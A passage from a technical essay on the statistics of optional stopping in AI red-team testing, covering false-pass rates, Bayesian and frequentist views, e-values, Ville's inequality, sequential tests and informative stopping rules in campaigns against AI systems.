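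The false-pass probability is 0.0495 + 0.0260, or about 7.6%. It exceeds 5% because a weak system gets two chances to pass, and each test's 5% limit covers only one of them. If the team also allows a second success and extends to 628 attempts, where two successes still count as a pass, the probability rises to 9.3%. With no limit on extensions, a system at exactly 1% will eventually pass with probability 1, for the same reason that the researcher above eventually gets a significant result.

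Fletcher cites a psychology simulation by Simmons and colleagues (2011), in which simulated researchers collected 20 observations per group and added 10 more if the first result was not significant. This raised the false-positive rate by about 50%, almost the same as the rise from 5% to 7.6%.

The error is largest for systems at the limit. If p is 2%, the extension to 473 raises the false-pass probability only from 0.24% to 0.28%. Someone who would be nearly as happy with a rate of 1% as with 0.9% loses little when a system at 1% passes. The problem is worse for a regulator who has set 1% as a firm limit and promised a 5% error rate, because the actual error rate is higher than promised.

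Frequentists allow extensions if the team accounts for them in the plan. A team could require no successes in the first 368 attempts, and allow one success in total if it extends to 555. The combined false-pass probability is then about 3.9%.

The right frequentist conclusion is less clear when the first 299 attempts all fail and the team never needs the extension. The record is the same whether or not the team would have continued after a success. Mayo's 2025 post discusses a researcher who planned and took 100 observations and obtained a p-value of 0.02. She reads Berger and Wolpert as implying that a frequentist would have to raise this value because the researcher might have been tempted to continue after a disappointing result. She calls that "crazy" because frequentists correct for the procedure the researcher followed, not for possible misconduct.

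That seems right for a team with a plan. But if a red team never decided what it would do after a successful attack, it is unclear whether its 299 clean attempts came from a test with a 5% false-pass probability or one with 7.6%.

### What a proper prior prevents

The flat prior left the Bayesian especially open to this objection. Its total over all values of μ is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution, and statisticians call such priors improper. Fletcher reports that Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, following earlier work by Savage, Kerridge and Cornfield, showed in 1996 that foregone conclusions disappear if the prior is countably additive. This is the ordinary requirement that the probabilities of separate possibilities add up, even when there are infinitely many of them. A Bayesian with such a prior who waits for the probability of a hypothesis to grow tenfold has, by their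 own reckoning, less than a 10% chance of ever seeing it happen.

The probability a Bayesian gives a hypothesis now must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it later. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 10% and plans to collect data until it reaches 95%. Their chance of getting there is at most about 10.5%, because a higher chance would raise that average above 10%.

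Still, a proper prior does not guarantee that the 95% interval will contain zero. Suppose the prior for μ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The interval changes slightly, but if μ is exactly zero, a researcher who keeps collecting data can still exclude it. This prior gives that value no probability from the start, so the Bayesian has not become wrongly confident of anything they had doubted. The protection applies to hypotheses with positive prior probability, and otherwise only on average over the prior.

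A reader who thinks that μ may well be exactly zero should use a prior that reflects this, for example one that gives zero half the probability and spreads the other half over the same normal distribution. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio in which each hypothesis may cover many values, weighted by a prior. The table shows the Bayes factor when the average is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero.

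| Measurements when the researcher stops | What the data favour | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | μ is not zero | 1.7 |
| 100 | μ is zero | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | μ is zero | 14.7 |

All three results are significant at the 5% level by the fixed-sample calculation. But a researcher who needed 10,000 measurements to reach significance has given this reader fairly good evidence that μ is zero, because an average so close to zero would be unlikely if μ were drawn from the normal distribution.

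Berger and Wolpert suggest that a Bayesian might put some probability on zero after hearing about the stopping rule, in case the experimenter chose it because they knew something. Fletcher replies that the rule would then be informative, and the stopping rule principle does not cover informative rules. This defence of the principle works only if the reader had reason to take zero seriously regardless of the stopping rule.

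### The 1/k bound

If a simple hypothesis (one that fixes the probability of every result) is true, the chance that the likelihood ratio in favour of a given rival ever reaches k is at most 1/k, however often the researcher looks and however long they continue. This bound doesn't depend on priors.

The proof is short when the possible records can be listed. It starts with every record in which the ratio first reaches k at the last observation.

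1. For each of these records, the probability under the rival is at least k times the probability under the true hypothesis. So the probability under the true hypothesis is at most 1/k of the probability under the rival.
2. No two of these records can occur in the same experiment, because the ratio reaches k for the first time only once. Their probabilities under the rival therefore add up to at most 1.
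3. Their probabilities under the true hypothesis therefore add up to at most 1/k.

Gandenberger (2018), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, calls this the "universal bound" and cites Robbins (1970).

Suppose a red team is testing a weak system, with p = 1%, and the rival hypothesis is that the system is strong, with p = 0.1%. If the team passes the system as soon as the likelihood ratio in favour of the strong hypothesis reaches 20, the weak system has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, however many times the team extends the test. Systems with a higher p have no greater chance. Reaching 20 takes 332 failed attempts with no successes. Each success divides the ratio by 10, and the team needs about 255 further failures to offset it.

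| Successes in the record | Attempts needed for 95% confidence | False-pass probability so far | Attempts needed for a ratio of 20 | False-pass probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5.0% | 332 | 3.6% |
| 1 | 473 | 7.6% | 587 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 628 | 9.3% | 842 | 4.8% |
| No limit | – | 100% | – | at most 5% |

The freedom to extend costs 33 more attempts on a clean record and 114 more on a record with one success. (The likelihood ratio here is the simplest kind of e-value, a measure of evidence against a hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.)

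Good and Savage both used the bound to defend Bayesian methods. It answers the extreme form of the objection, because nobody can be sure of getting a likelihood ratio of 20 against a true simple hypothesis. However, a regulator's hypothesis is seldom simple. For example, "This system fails the requirement" covers every p of 1% or more.

### Different senses of handling optional stopping

Bayesians often say their methods can handle optional stopping. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, find that different authors mean different things by this. Some mean that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, which is true because the stopping part cancels. Others mean calibration, and others mean control of false positives.

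Calibration means that conclusions drawn from evidence of a given strength are right as often as that strength implies. Suppose 1,000 weak systems (p = 1%) and 1,000 strong ones (p = 0.1%) go through the test with one extension. About 26 weak systems and 186 strong ones will pass with exactly one success in the first 299 attempts and none in the next 174. That ratio of about 7.2 strong systems to each weak one matches the likelihood ratio for one success in 473 attempts. Readers who see that record and ignore the stopping rule will therefore draw calibrated conclusions.

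The 7.6% is still correct as the share of weak systems that pass, but calibration concerns the share of passing systems that are weak. The extension also raises the share of strong systems that pass from 74% to 93%, a benefit that the 7.6% does not reflect.

Jeffrey Rouder argued in 2014 that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians because their odds remain calibrated. He simulated 40,000 experiments, stopping each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, each hypothesis was true about as often as those odds implied.

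Rouder had drawn the true effects from the same prior that the analysis used. De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, repeated this kind of simulation with a fixed true effect. They imagined a new fertiliser for wheat that normally grows to 1 metre and set the true mean height with it at 1.3 metres, while the analysis kept a standard wide prior for the effect. The calculated odds were somewhat off with a fixed sample size and much further off with optional stopping, where on average they overstated the evidence.

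This matters because people often choose priors for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald offered several Bayesians a bet based on the Jeffreys prior for a success rate. The Bayesian would win 11 cents if the rate was within one percentage point of 0% or 100%, and lose a dollar if it was within one point of 50%. Under the prior, the first range is about ten times as probable as the second, so the bet is a good one, but most of them refused it.

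The Jeffreys prior also depends on the stopping rule. It is proper if the team plans a fixed number of attempts, but improper if it plans to stop after a fixed number of successes. A reader who uses this prior therefore needs to know the team's plan.

The 1/k bound fully guarantees control of false positives only against a simple hypothesis. Hendriksen and colleagues show that when the hypothesis covers many values of p, the bound still holds on average over the prior, and that in certain special models it holds for each value.

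A low average error rate across the prior can hide a high error rate for particular systems. A reader with a uniform prior on p might pass a system once the probability that p is below 1% reaches 95%. This takes 298 clean attempts, or one success in 472, and so on, which is almost exactly the tester's schedule above. To move the reader's odds from 1:99 to 19:1, the evidence must favour "below 1%" by a factor of 1,881. By the 1/k bound, fewer than one in 1,800 of the unsafe systems in that prior will ever pass. But most of those systems have success rates far above 1% and fail almost at once. A system at exactly 1% is certain to pass eventually if the team can keep extending the test.

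For exploratory work, Hendriksen and colleagues regard calibration and independence from the stopping rule as useful sanity checks. When the stakes are high, as in a clinical trial that determines whether a drug reaches the market, they think most researchers will want the error rate to hold for every version of the hypothesis and not just on average. By that reasoning, a test used to decide whether to release an AI system should meet the stricter requirement.

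### Should the reliability of the experiment count?

The replies so far set bounds on how often optional stopping can mislead. Some critics think this misses the point because an experiment's tendency to mislead should count when someone weighs its result. Backe (1999) described reliability as "how well an experiment can distinguish a true hypothesis from among alternatives", but wanted Bayesians to consider it when choosing a stopping rule. Fletcher objects that this advice doesn't help people interpret experiments that others have already finished.

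He defines reliability as the probability that an experiment will not support a hypothesis beyond some chosen degree when a rival is true. A matching definition covers wrongly failing to support a true hypothesis. His example returns to the fruit flies, with only two possible proportions of white-eyed flies, 0.5 and 0.6. Researchers stop as soon as the data favour 0.6, which happens when white-eyed flies first outnumber red-eyed ones, or after seven flies. If the true proportion is 0.5, they have a 73% chance of ending with evidence for 0.6. Researchers who catch one fly and stop have a 50% chance. If both teams catch a single white-eyed fly, the stopping rule principle implies that they have the same evidence.

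Fletcher derives from this two possible requirements for an account of evidence. The first is that experiments must reach some minimum reliability before their results count as support. The second is only that large differences in reliability must make some difference to the strength of otherwise identical results.

The 73% is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers' evidence for 0.6 has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2, and the 1/k bound allows a ratio that small up to 83% of the time. For a ratio of 20 or more, the bound keeps the error at 5% or below, so a suitable version of the minimum requirement is compatible with the stopping rule principle, at least for simple hypotheses. The principle conflicts more sharply with the other requirement, because it never allows a difference in reliability to matter when the data are the same.

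Berger and Wolpert argue that letting the stopping rule matter leads to worse decisions. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a red team makes 300 attempts or stops at its first success. Under either plan, the probability of 299 failures followed by one success is p(1 − p)^299, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose an analyst who sees this record estimates p as 0.4% under one plan and 0.2% under the other. Whenever the record appears, the two plans are equally likely to have produced it. If estimates are judged by squared error, the analyst would do better on average, whatever the true p, to estimate 0.3% in both cases.

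Fletcher answers that the argument relies on the conditionality principle, under which using a coin toss to choose the experiment does not affect the evidence. An experiment's reliability depends on what would happen over many repetitions. Repeating the whole procedure, in which a coin toss selects one of two experiments to run, differs from repeating only the chosen experiment. Anyone who wants evidence to depend on reliability in Fletcher's stronger sense should therefore reject conditionality.

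That seems hard to accept, given the example of the coin flip that decided between 300 attempts and 30. Fletcher accepts it, and says he aims less to convert committed defenders of the stopping rule principle than to make clear what they have to deny.

Katie Steele offers another explanation of why people distrust optional stopping. They suspect the kind of experimenter who would choose it, so they treat the choice itself as evidence. Fletcher quotes a reply by Mayo and Michael Kruse that an experimenter determined to show an effect may know that it exists. Fletcher adds that honest researchers also stop when their results look convincing, so the worry about reliability can't come only from suspicion of fraud.

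### A regulator who has to set a rule

Gandenberger agrees with Bayesians that stopping rules don't change the evidence, but also with frequentists that they often matter when deciding what to do. In his example, two scientists test the same drug. Charis wants regulators to approve it only if it works, and fixes the number of patients in advance. Mammona owns shares in the company and stops as soon as the results look good enough, or when her money runs out. By chance, they treat the same patients and get the same results. Gandenberger thinks the regulator, Krino, should have the same beliefs about the drug in both cases. But if Krino always treats the two designs alike, scientists will learn this and choose Mammona's.

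The same problem arises if a regulator announces that a system will pass whenever the likelihood ratio for the strong hypothesis over the weak one is at least 15. This is the right threshold for someone who starts at even odds and thinks that releasing a weak system is 15 times as bad as holding back a strong one. A developer could make 1,000 attempts and then calculate the ratio, or calculate it after every attempt and stop when it reaches 15 or after 1,000 attempts, whichever comes first.

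| | 1,000 attempts, then calculate | Stop as soon as the ratio reaches 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak systems that pass | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| Strong systems that pass | 92.0% | 96.7% |

Stopping early gives weak systems an extra 6.1 percentage points and strong ones an extra 4.7. Gandenberger's condition is that the regulator should discourage the early-stopping design if the increase for weak systems, multiplied by the odds that the system is weak and by the relative cost of the error, exceeds the increase for strong ones. Here the product is about 92 points against 4.7. The regulator could demand a higher ratio from developers who stop early, or refuse their results altogether. (This ignores the cost of the extra attempts.)

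None of this changes what a particular record shows, but the 1,000-attempt test will usually give the regulator a much clearer answer. A developer who wants approval has no reason to continue after reaching the threshold, even if the next few hundred attempts would have exposed a weak system.

The policy works only if the regulator commits to it beforehand. Once a developer has stopped early and submitted a ratio of 15, the regulator gains nothing in that case by rejecting it. If developers expect the regulator to accept such results anyway, the threat of rejection won't deter them. Gandenberger avoids this problem by assuming that Krino must fix the rule in advance and follow it.

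Gandenberger also considers the last survivor of an apocalypse, who is ill and finds a supply of the drug with Mammona's report. Nobody will respond to the survivor's choice, so he concludes that the stopping rule should play no part in it, though he concedes that this may seem counterintuitive. Ordinary readers are seldom in that position. He counts journal editors, journalists and the general public among those whose reactions may influence how scientists design experiments. A company that reads one red-team report before buying an AI system has little influence alone, but if every buyer ignored stopping rules, developers would have little reason to fix the length of their tests in advance.

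## Tests that stay valid whenever the search ends

A regulator who worries about early stopping doesn't have to ban it, because developers can use a test that keeps the false-pass probability at or below 5% no matter when or why they stop.

Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) survey these methods in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. They cite an anonymous poll of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. One researcher whose team had done this said it "seemed like saving money". Ramdas and colleagues think that disapproving of the practice has achieved little, and that researchers need tools that let them check results while collecting data.

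### A bet against the weak system

These tests are based on a betting game. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and, at each attempt, bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. If the sceptic gets rich, the hypothesis is probably false.

Suppose a red team wants to reject the hypothesis that p is at least 1%. Rejecting it means passing the system. The sceptic bets as if p were 0.1%, and the team keeps a running total of the sceptic's money:

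- After a failed attempt, multiply the total by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
- After a success, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

Each multiplier is the probability of the outcome at p = 0.1% divided by its probability at p = 1%. With no successes, the product of the multipliers is 2.5 after 100 attempts, 6.1 after 200 and 15.1 after 300. A single success reduces it by 90%.

If p is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

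0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999 + 0.001 = 1

For other rates it is (1 − p) × (0.999/0.99) + p × 0.1. Raising p shifts weight from the larger multiplier to the smaller one, so the average falls. At p = 2% it is about 0.991. It is therefore at most 1 for every p of 1% or more, which means the expected total cannot grow on a weak system:

1. Whatever the record so far, the expected total after the next attempt is the present total times the average multiplier, so it is no higher than the present total.
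2. The total starts at 1, so its expected value after any fixed number of attempts is at most 1.
3. Stopping has the same effect as multiplying by 1 from then on. The team can base this decision on everything it has seen without raising the expected value above 1.

The total is therefore an e-value at whatever point the team stops. The argument requires only that, if the hypothesis is true, each attempt has at least a 1% chance of success given everything that happened before it, so p can vary from one attempt to the next.

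### Ville's inequality

In 1939 the mathematician Jean Ville proved that a total of this kind, starting from 1, has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k. He called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin because it limits a gambler's chance of winning the casino's entire capital. The 1/k bound on likelihood ratios against a simple hypothesis is a special case. Ville's inequality also holds for the red team's total for every p of 1% or more, which is what regulators usually require.

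*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) contains a short proof that at most 5% of campaigns against a weak system can reach a total of 20, however long the team continues. If the team freezes the total when it first reaches 20, the expected value is still at most 1, because freezing is a form of stopping. If more than 5% of campaigns reached 20, those campaigns alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected value. The other campaigns cannot offset this because the total is never negative, so the expected value would exceed 1.

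The inequality is slightly loose when a total jumps past the threshold. Here the total rises by less than 1% per attempt, so it is between 20 and 20.2 when it crosses. A system at exactly 1% therefore has just under a 5% chance of ever passing.

### Wald's two limits

Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test in the 1940s. It uses the same running product with two limits, and testing stops with one verdict if the product reaches the upper limit and the other if it reaches the lower. Suppose a team will accept roughly a 5% chance of passing a system at 1% and a 10% chance of failing one at 0.1%. Wald's approximate limits are then 18 and 0.105, and a success in any of the first six attempts would fail the system immediately.

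Wald's test can save many trials. In an example from *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents after changes, a developer checks whether an agent still succeeds at 90% of its tasks or has slipped to 80%. A fixed design needs about 109 trials. Wald's test needs about 52 on average if the agent is still at 90%, and about 34 if it has slipped.

Wald's plan requires the team to stop at either limit. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that the test based on multiplying likelihood ratios is Wald's test without the lower limit. Ramdas and colleagues compare their approach to the "power-one tests" of Darling and Robbins (1968), in which researchers can continue as long as they haven't rejected the hypothesis.

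Without the lower limit, the test can't show that a system is weak. A team that also wants to test for weakness can keep a second total that bets the other way, multiplying it by 0.99/0.999 after each failure and by 10 after each success. Two successes in the first few attempts would bring this total to almost 100.

### What the extra attempts buy

The total reaches 20 after 332 clean attempts, 33 more than the fixed design needs. In exchange, the team can look at the results after every attempt, continue after a success without having planned to, and stop when the money runs out. If it stops at a total of 12, it hasn't reached the threshold, but that total is still a valid e-value that another team can build on.

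Ramdas and colleagues explain that e-values from independent experiments can be multiplied. One team might reach an e-value of 4 after 154 clean attempts, and a second might reach 5 after 178 more. The product, 20, is a valid e-value even if the second team started only because the first result looked promising.

They also warn against "betting the farm", or betting in a way that can reduce the total to zero. A sceptic who bets that p is exactly 0 multiplies the total by 1/0.99 after each failure and reaches 20 after 299 failures in a row, as quickly as the fixed design. But a single success reduces the total to zero, and no later evidence can raise it again.

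This bet is the fixed design in another form. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes how to turn a fixed-length test into a sequential one by tracking the probability that it will end in rejection. For the 299-attempt test, at p = 1%, this probability is 0.0495 at the start and reaches 1 after 299 failures. Dividing it by 0.0495 gives the total of the sceptic who bets on p = 0. So the freedom to stop does not by itself require more attempts, and the 33 extra attempts are needed for a test that can still reject after a success.

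A team can also split its stake, because a weighted average of e-values is an e-value if the team chooses the weights before seeing the data.

| How the team bets | Attempts to reach 20 with no success | Attempts to reach 20 with one success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on p = 0 | 299 | Never |
| Half on p = 0, half on p = 0.1% | 313 | 664 |
| Everything on p = 0.1% | 332 | 587 |

(The last column assumes that the success comes before the total has reached 20.)

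The bet on 0.1% also determines how soon a good system passes. If p really is 0.1%, the system is certain to pass eventually, and the logarithm of the total rises by about 0.0067 per attempt on average. Dividing ln 20 by this rate gives about 445 attempts to pass. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) derives this approximation for likelihood ratios in general.

A system with a rate of 0.5% also meets the requirement, but it has only about a 51% chance of ever passing, because the sceptic loses more on the successes than they gain on the failures. A team that expects a rate near 0.5% should bet on a rate closer to 0.5%, and will need many more attempts.

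### A bound that holds at every look

Regulators may want a bound on p as well as a pass-or-fail result. An ordinary 95% confidence bound assumes that the team fixed the number of attempts in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of bounds or intervals, one after each attempt, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value.

The team can get an upper bound on the success rate that holds at every look by running many tests at once. For every candidate rate r above 0.1%, it keeps a running product, multiplying it by 0.999/(1 − r) after each failure and by 0.001/r after each success. It discards r when the product reaches 20. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded, so the highest remaining candidate is the upper bound. The table shows the bounds when no attempt succeeds.

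| Clean attempts | 95% bound with the number fixed in advance | 95% bound valid at every look |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 1.09% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.20% |

The gap matters more as the record grows, because every total comes from bets on a rate of 0.1% and the bound can never fall below that rate. A team that hopes to show a lower rate should put part of its stake on lower rates from the start.

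### Where Bayesians and frequentists still part

The total is also the likelihood ratio of p = 0.1% to p = 1%. A Bayesian who considers only these two rates and starts at even odds ends at 20 to 1 in favor of 0.1% after 332 clean attempts, whatever the team's reason for stopping. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues argue in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) that a frequentist can also ignore optional stopping when using Bayes factors against a precise hypothesis. To a frequentist, the prior over the alternatives only determines which alternatives the test has the most power against.

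The two readings diverge if the team reaches 20 after 332 clean attempts, then succeeds on the next. The total drops to 2 and the Bayesian's odds to 2 to 1. The frequentist test has already rejected the hypothesis, and its 5% guarantee still holds because it covers every look at the data. Ramdas and colleagues accept both calculations. The total can fall as evidence comes in, but 1 divided by its highest value remains a valid p-value, here about 0.05. A report should give the current total as well as the highest, because the highest alone would hide the later success from Bayesian readers.

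The two approaches also differ in what they count as a weak system. The frequentist guarantee covers every p of 1% or more, while the Bayes factor of 20 compares 0.1% with exactly 1%. Compared with 2%, the same 332 attempts favour 0.1% by a factor of almost 600. If a Bayesian splits the probability of a weak system equally between 1% and 2%, the Bayes factor in favour of 0.1% reaches 20 after only 262 clean attempts. That calculation is right for this prior, but a system at exactly 1% survives 262 attempts 7.2% of the time, so a threshold of 20 no longer keeps the error rate at or below 5% for every weak system.

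Ramdas and colleagues say that the match between e-values and Bayes factors does not generally extend to hypotheses that cover several rates. An e-value also leaves out the prior odds, which a Bayesian still has to supply.

### Savings when evaluating language models

Much of the recent work on stopping evaluations early concerns benchmark scores, which are usually far from zero. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) studied 206 vision-language models on a leaderboard that covers 31 benchmarks. Stopping once the 95% interval narrowed to ±2.5 points cut the cost by 80%, and stopping once further examples added little precision cut it by 44%.

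In group sequential testing, a method from clinical trials, researchers analyze the data a set number of times and use a stricter threshold at each look than they would for a single test. The method assumes independent observations, an approximately normal test statistic and a number of looks fixed in advance. A red team that expects about three successes in 300 attempts can't rely on the normal approximation.

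*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents Bayesian software, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, that stops testing when the credible interval (the range that holds a given share of the posterior probability) is narrow enough. In nine validation runs of about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have cut 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

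These savings don't apply to rare attacks. The runs used an interval width of five percentage points, which is too wide to separate a success rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. Pilditch includes a safeguard that treats the interval as five times wider when estimated performance is below 1%, so that testing continues longer. He tested it separately because no score in the nine runs fell below about 5%. The rule also controls precision, not the probability of a false pass.

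*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses e-values directly to build confidence sequences for a model's average accuracy on a fixed set of questions. It chooses which question to ask next using predictions based on the records of earlier models. If those predictions are wrong, the guarantee still holds but the interval narrows more slowly. The paper is a preliminary version, and in its simulations, choosing questions at random was often about as good as the cleverer rules. One reason is that the sceptic must make smaller bets to avoid ruin when a rule rarely picks certain questions.

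The closest work to red teaming is *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), which sets up two hypotheses for the auditor to test. The "model's null" is that the system has no failure modes, and the "auditor's null" is that the auditor will find one. Evidence against the model's null shows that the system is not robust, and evidence against the auditor's null lets the system pass. An audit can also end without a verdict. The auditor can choose each test based on earlier results. In one experiment with an automated auditor, the test detected that a language-model pipeline for extracting patients' social circumstances from clinical notes was not robust.

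As the paper acknowledges, a pass in such an audit means little if the auditor is weak. The red team's total is limited in the same way, because the 5% guarantee applies only to that team's own success rate.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same mathematics to failures that testing has not yet revealed. The procedure stops when an upper bound on their probability falls below a chosen tolerance.

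### What the method cannot repair

Ville's inequality limits the chance that a single total ever reaches 20. That limit does not hold for the published total if a developer starts a new total for each of several campaigns and publishes only the best. Averaging the totals from all the campaigns would preserve the guarantee, but readers can do that only if they have every total.

The total also has to go back to 1 when the developer updates the model, because attempts on the old version aren't evidence about the new one. Suppose a team makes 300 clean attempts and carries its total of 15.1 over to the updated model. Another 32 clean attempts would take the total past 20, and a new version with a success rate of exactly 1% would produce 32 clean attempts in a row about 72% of the time. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) describes a related sequential betting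 test for whether a model's behaviour has shifted. A team can use it to detect such changes, but would still have to reset the total.

Dependent attempts can break the guarantee without leaving any sign in the log. Suppose a team picks one line of attack and uses it for the whole campaign. Half the lines never work, and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, so the average success rate is 1%. A team that picked a useless line is certain to pass the system, so the false-pass probability is about 50%, while the team would believe it was 5%. The proof fails because each failed attempt makes it more likely that the team picked a useless line, which lowers the next attempt's chance of success below 1%.

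*Realized versus Population Reliability* (2026) identifies the same problem when a language model's answers are correlated. The standard certificate controls the error for the rate in a particular run, but is too generous as a claim about the average over runs.

One remedy is to bet on independent groups of attempts. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a framework for auditing how vision-language models read financial price charts, does this by scoring whole episodes instead of the related items within them. For a red team, each independently chosen line of attack would count as one unit. A campaign of 332 attempts along five lines would then have five observations, too few to show that the average rate is below 1%.

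## When the reason for stopping, or the order of attempts, carries information

When a stopping rule is informative, meaning that it tells a reader something about the system that the recorded attempts do not, the stopping part of the likelihood no longer cancels:

likelihood ratio = ratio of the data parts × ratio of the stopping parts

Bayesians accept as readily as frequentists that the reason for stopping can carry information. Berger and Wolpert's version of the stopping rule principle covers only stopping for reasons that, given the data, do not depend on the unknown quantity. It is hard to tell whether a particular red-team campaign ended for such a reason.

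### Why the campaign ended at 300

Suppose a campaign has made 300 attempts without a success. The failures alone favour the strong system (p = 0.1%) over the weak one (p = 1%) by a factor of 15. The table gives the chance that the campaign then ends for each of four reasons. The percentages for the attackers and the developer are invented.

| Why the campaign ended | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Likelihood ratio for strong |
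|---|---|---|---|
| The budget covered 300 attempts | 100% | 100% | 15 |
| The attackers judged the system too strong to break | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| The developer withdrew access after seeing promising leads | 5% | 40% | 1.9 |
| The team stopped because it knew the next attempt would succeed | 0.1% | 1% | 1.5 |

Stopping when a fixed budget runs out gives no information about the system beyond what is in the log, and neither does stopping at a release date set months earlier. If the company brings that date forward because of something it learned about the system outside the log, the date becomes informative.

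Attackers who give up may know more than the log contains, because they have read the replies and may have noticed that nothing they tried came close. If that judgement is twice as common against strong systems as against weak ones, it doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the system being strong. But their decision adds nothing if they gave up only because 300 attempts had failed, since the failures are already in the log, or if they tire equally fast against any system. To weigh a team's decision to stop, a reader would need to know how often the same team had given up on systems that others later broke.

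A developer's decision to withdraw access can undo most of the evidence. In the table, the developer ends the campaign whenever the attackers have a promising lead, and weak systems produce leads eight times as often. If the team had recorded its leads, the reader would get the same 1.9 from the log and could ignore the reason for stopping. So it helps to record partial successes as well as full ones.

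Readers often don't know why a campaign ended. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the budget was 300 attempts and a 20% chance that the developer would withdraw access on seeing a lead and otherwise let the testing go on. If the chance of a lead is 0.05 for a strong system and 0.40 for a weak one, the campaign ends at 300 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 if the system is strong, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.88 if it is weak. The likelihood ratio in favour of a strong system falls only from 15 to about 14. A mild suspicion lowers the ratio little when an innocent explanation fits. If the report gives a plan of 1,000 attempts and no reason for ending at 300, the budget no longer explains the ending, and the same suspicion lowers the ratio much more.

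Developers decide who may test their models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that only selected US organisations can currently use Claude Mythos 5.1. A rule that admits testers by country is noninformative about the model's safeguards, though it leaves readers with fewer results.

### Stopping just short of a success

The last row of the table resembles an example in Lindsey's *Stopping rules and the likelihood function* (1997). An experimenter reports three trials with one success. Unknown to the statistician, the experimenter also saw a fourth trial, and had decided to report only the first three if it failed and all four if it succeeded. The report looks exactly like one from a plan to make three trials, but it leaves out a fourth trial that failed. The likelihood should be p(1 − p)³ instead of p(1 − p)².

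Lindsey contrasts this with a similar-sounding rule, under which the experimenter stops if the third trial fails and otherwise runs one more. That rule is harmless because the decision uses only results that appear in the report. His test is whether the experimenter could have decided to stop without knowing anything that happened afterward.

A red team can fail this test even if it reports every completed attempt. The attackers may know that their next idea will work, and the campaign may end before they try it. A reader who knew this would count that idea as a success, and the 300 clean attempts would then favour the strong system by a factor of only 1.5.

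Lindsey concludes that the stopping rule principle "must be severely conditioned in order to be tenable". The usual statement of the principle already includes much of this condition, since it excludes informative rules. But Lindsey also objects to rules that prevent certain estimates from occurring, such as sampling until an average is far from zero. Defenders of the principle would say that the full record still contains all the evidence in that case.

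### Attackers who learn

Even a campaign cut short for an innocent reason can provide less evidence than its length suggests. In many campaigns, attackers spend the first hours learning how the system responds and are more likely to succeed once they know.

The hazard is the chance of success per hour at a given moment, if no attack has succeeded yet. Adding it up over the campaign gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and the probability of no success by time t is

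P(no success by t) = e^(−H(t))

If the hazard is constant, the cumulative hazard H(t) grows in proportion to time, so each hour adds the same amount. If the hazard starts at zero and rises at a constant rate, H(t) grows with the square of time, so half the usual time gives a quarter of the usual cumulative hazard.

Suppose a team usually spends 40 hours on a system. Over that time the cumulative hazard is 3 for a weak system and 0.3 for a strong one, so a weak system survives 5% of the time and a strong one 74%. The likelihood ratio after 40 clean hours is therefore e^2.7, or about 15, in favor of the strong system. The table shows how much evidence shorter campaigns provide.

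| Clean hours | Likelihood ratio, constant hazard | Likelihood ratio, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 15 | 15 |

Evidence from separate results adds up if we take logarithms of the likelihood ratios. Base-2 logarithms measure evidence in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. The 40 hours provide 3.9 bits. With a rising hazard, the first 20 hours provide slightly less than 1 bit, a quarter of the total. A reader who assumed a constant hazard would overestimate the evidence from a 20-hour campaign by a factor of two.

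Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence that learning helps. In *GPT-Red*, they compared automated attackers that had the same number of queries to an OpenAI model. An attacker that could learn from each reply succeeded on more test problems than one making independent tries, and the gap grew with the number of queries. This experiment does not support a claim as strong as the square law, which is a convenient assumption. The true curve for a human team could have almost any shape.

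H(t) could also bend the other way. When attackers run out of ideas, their hazard falls, so their early hours provide more evidence than their later ones. If H(t) grew with the square root of time, half the usual time would provide 71% of the evidence.

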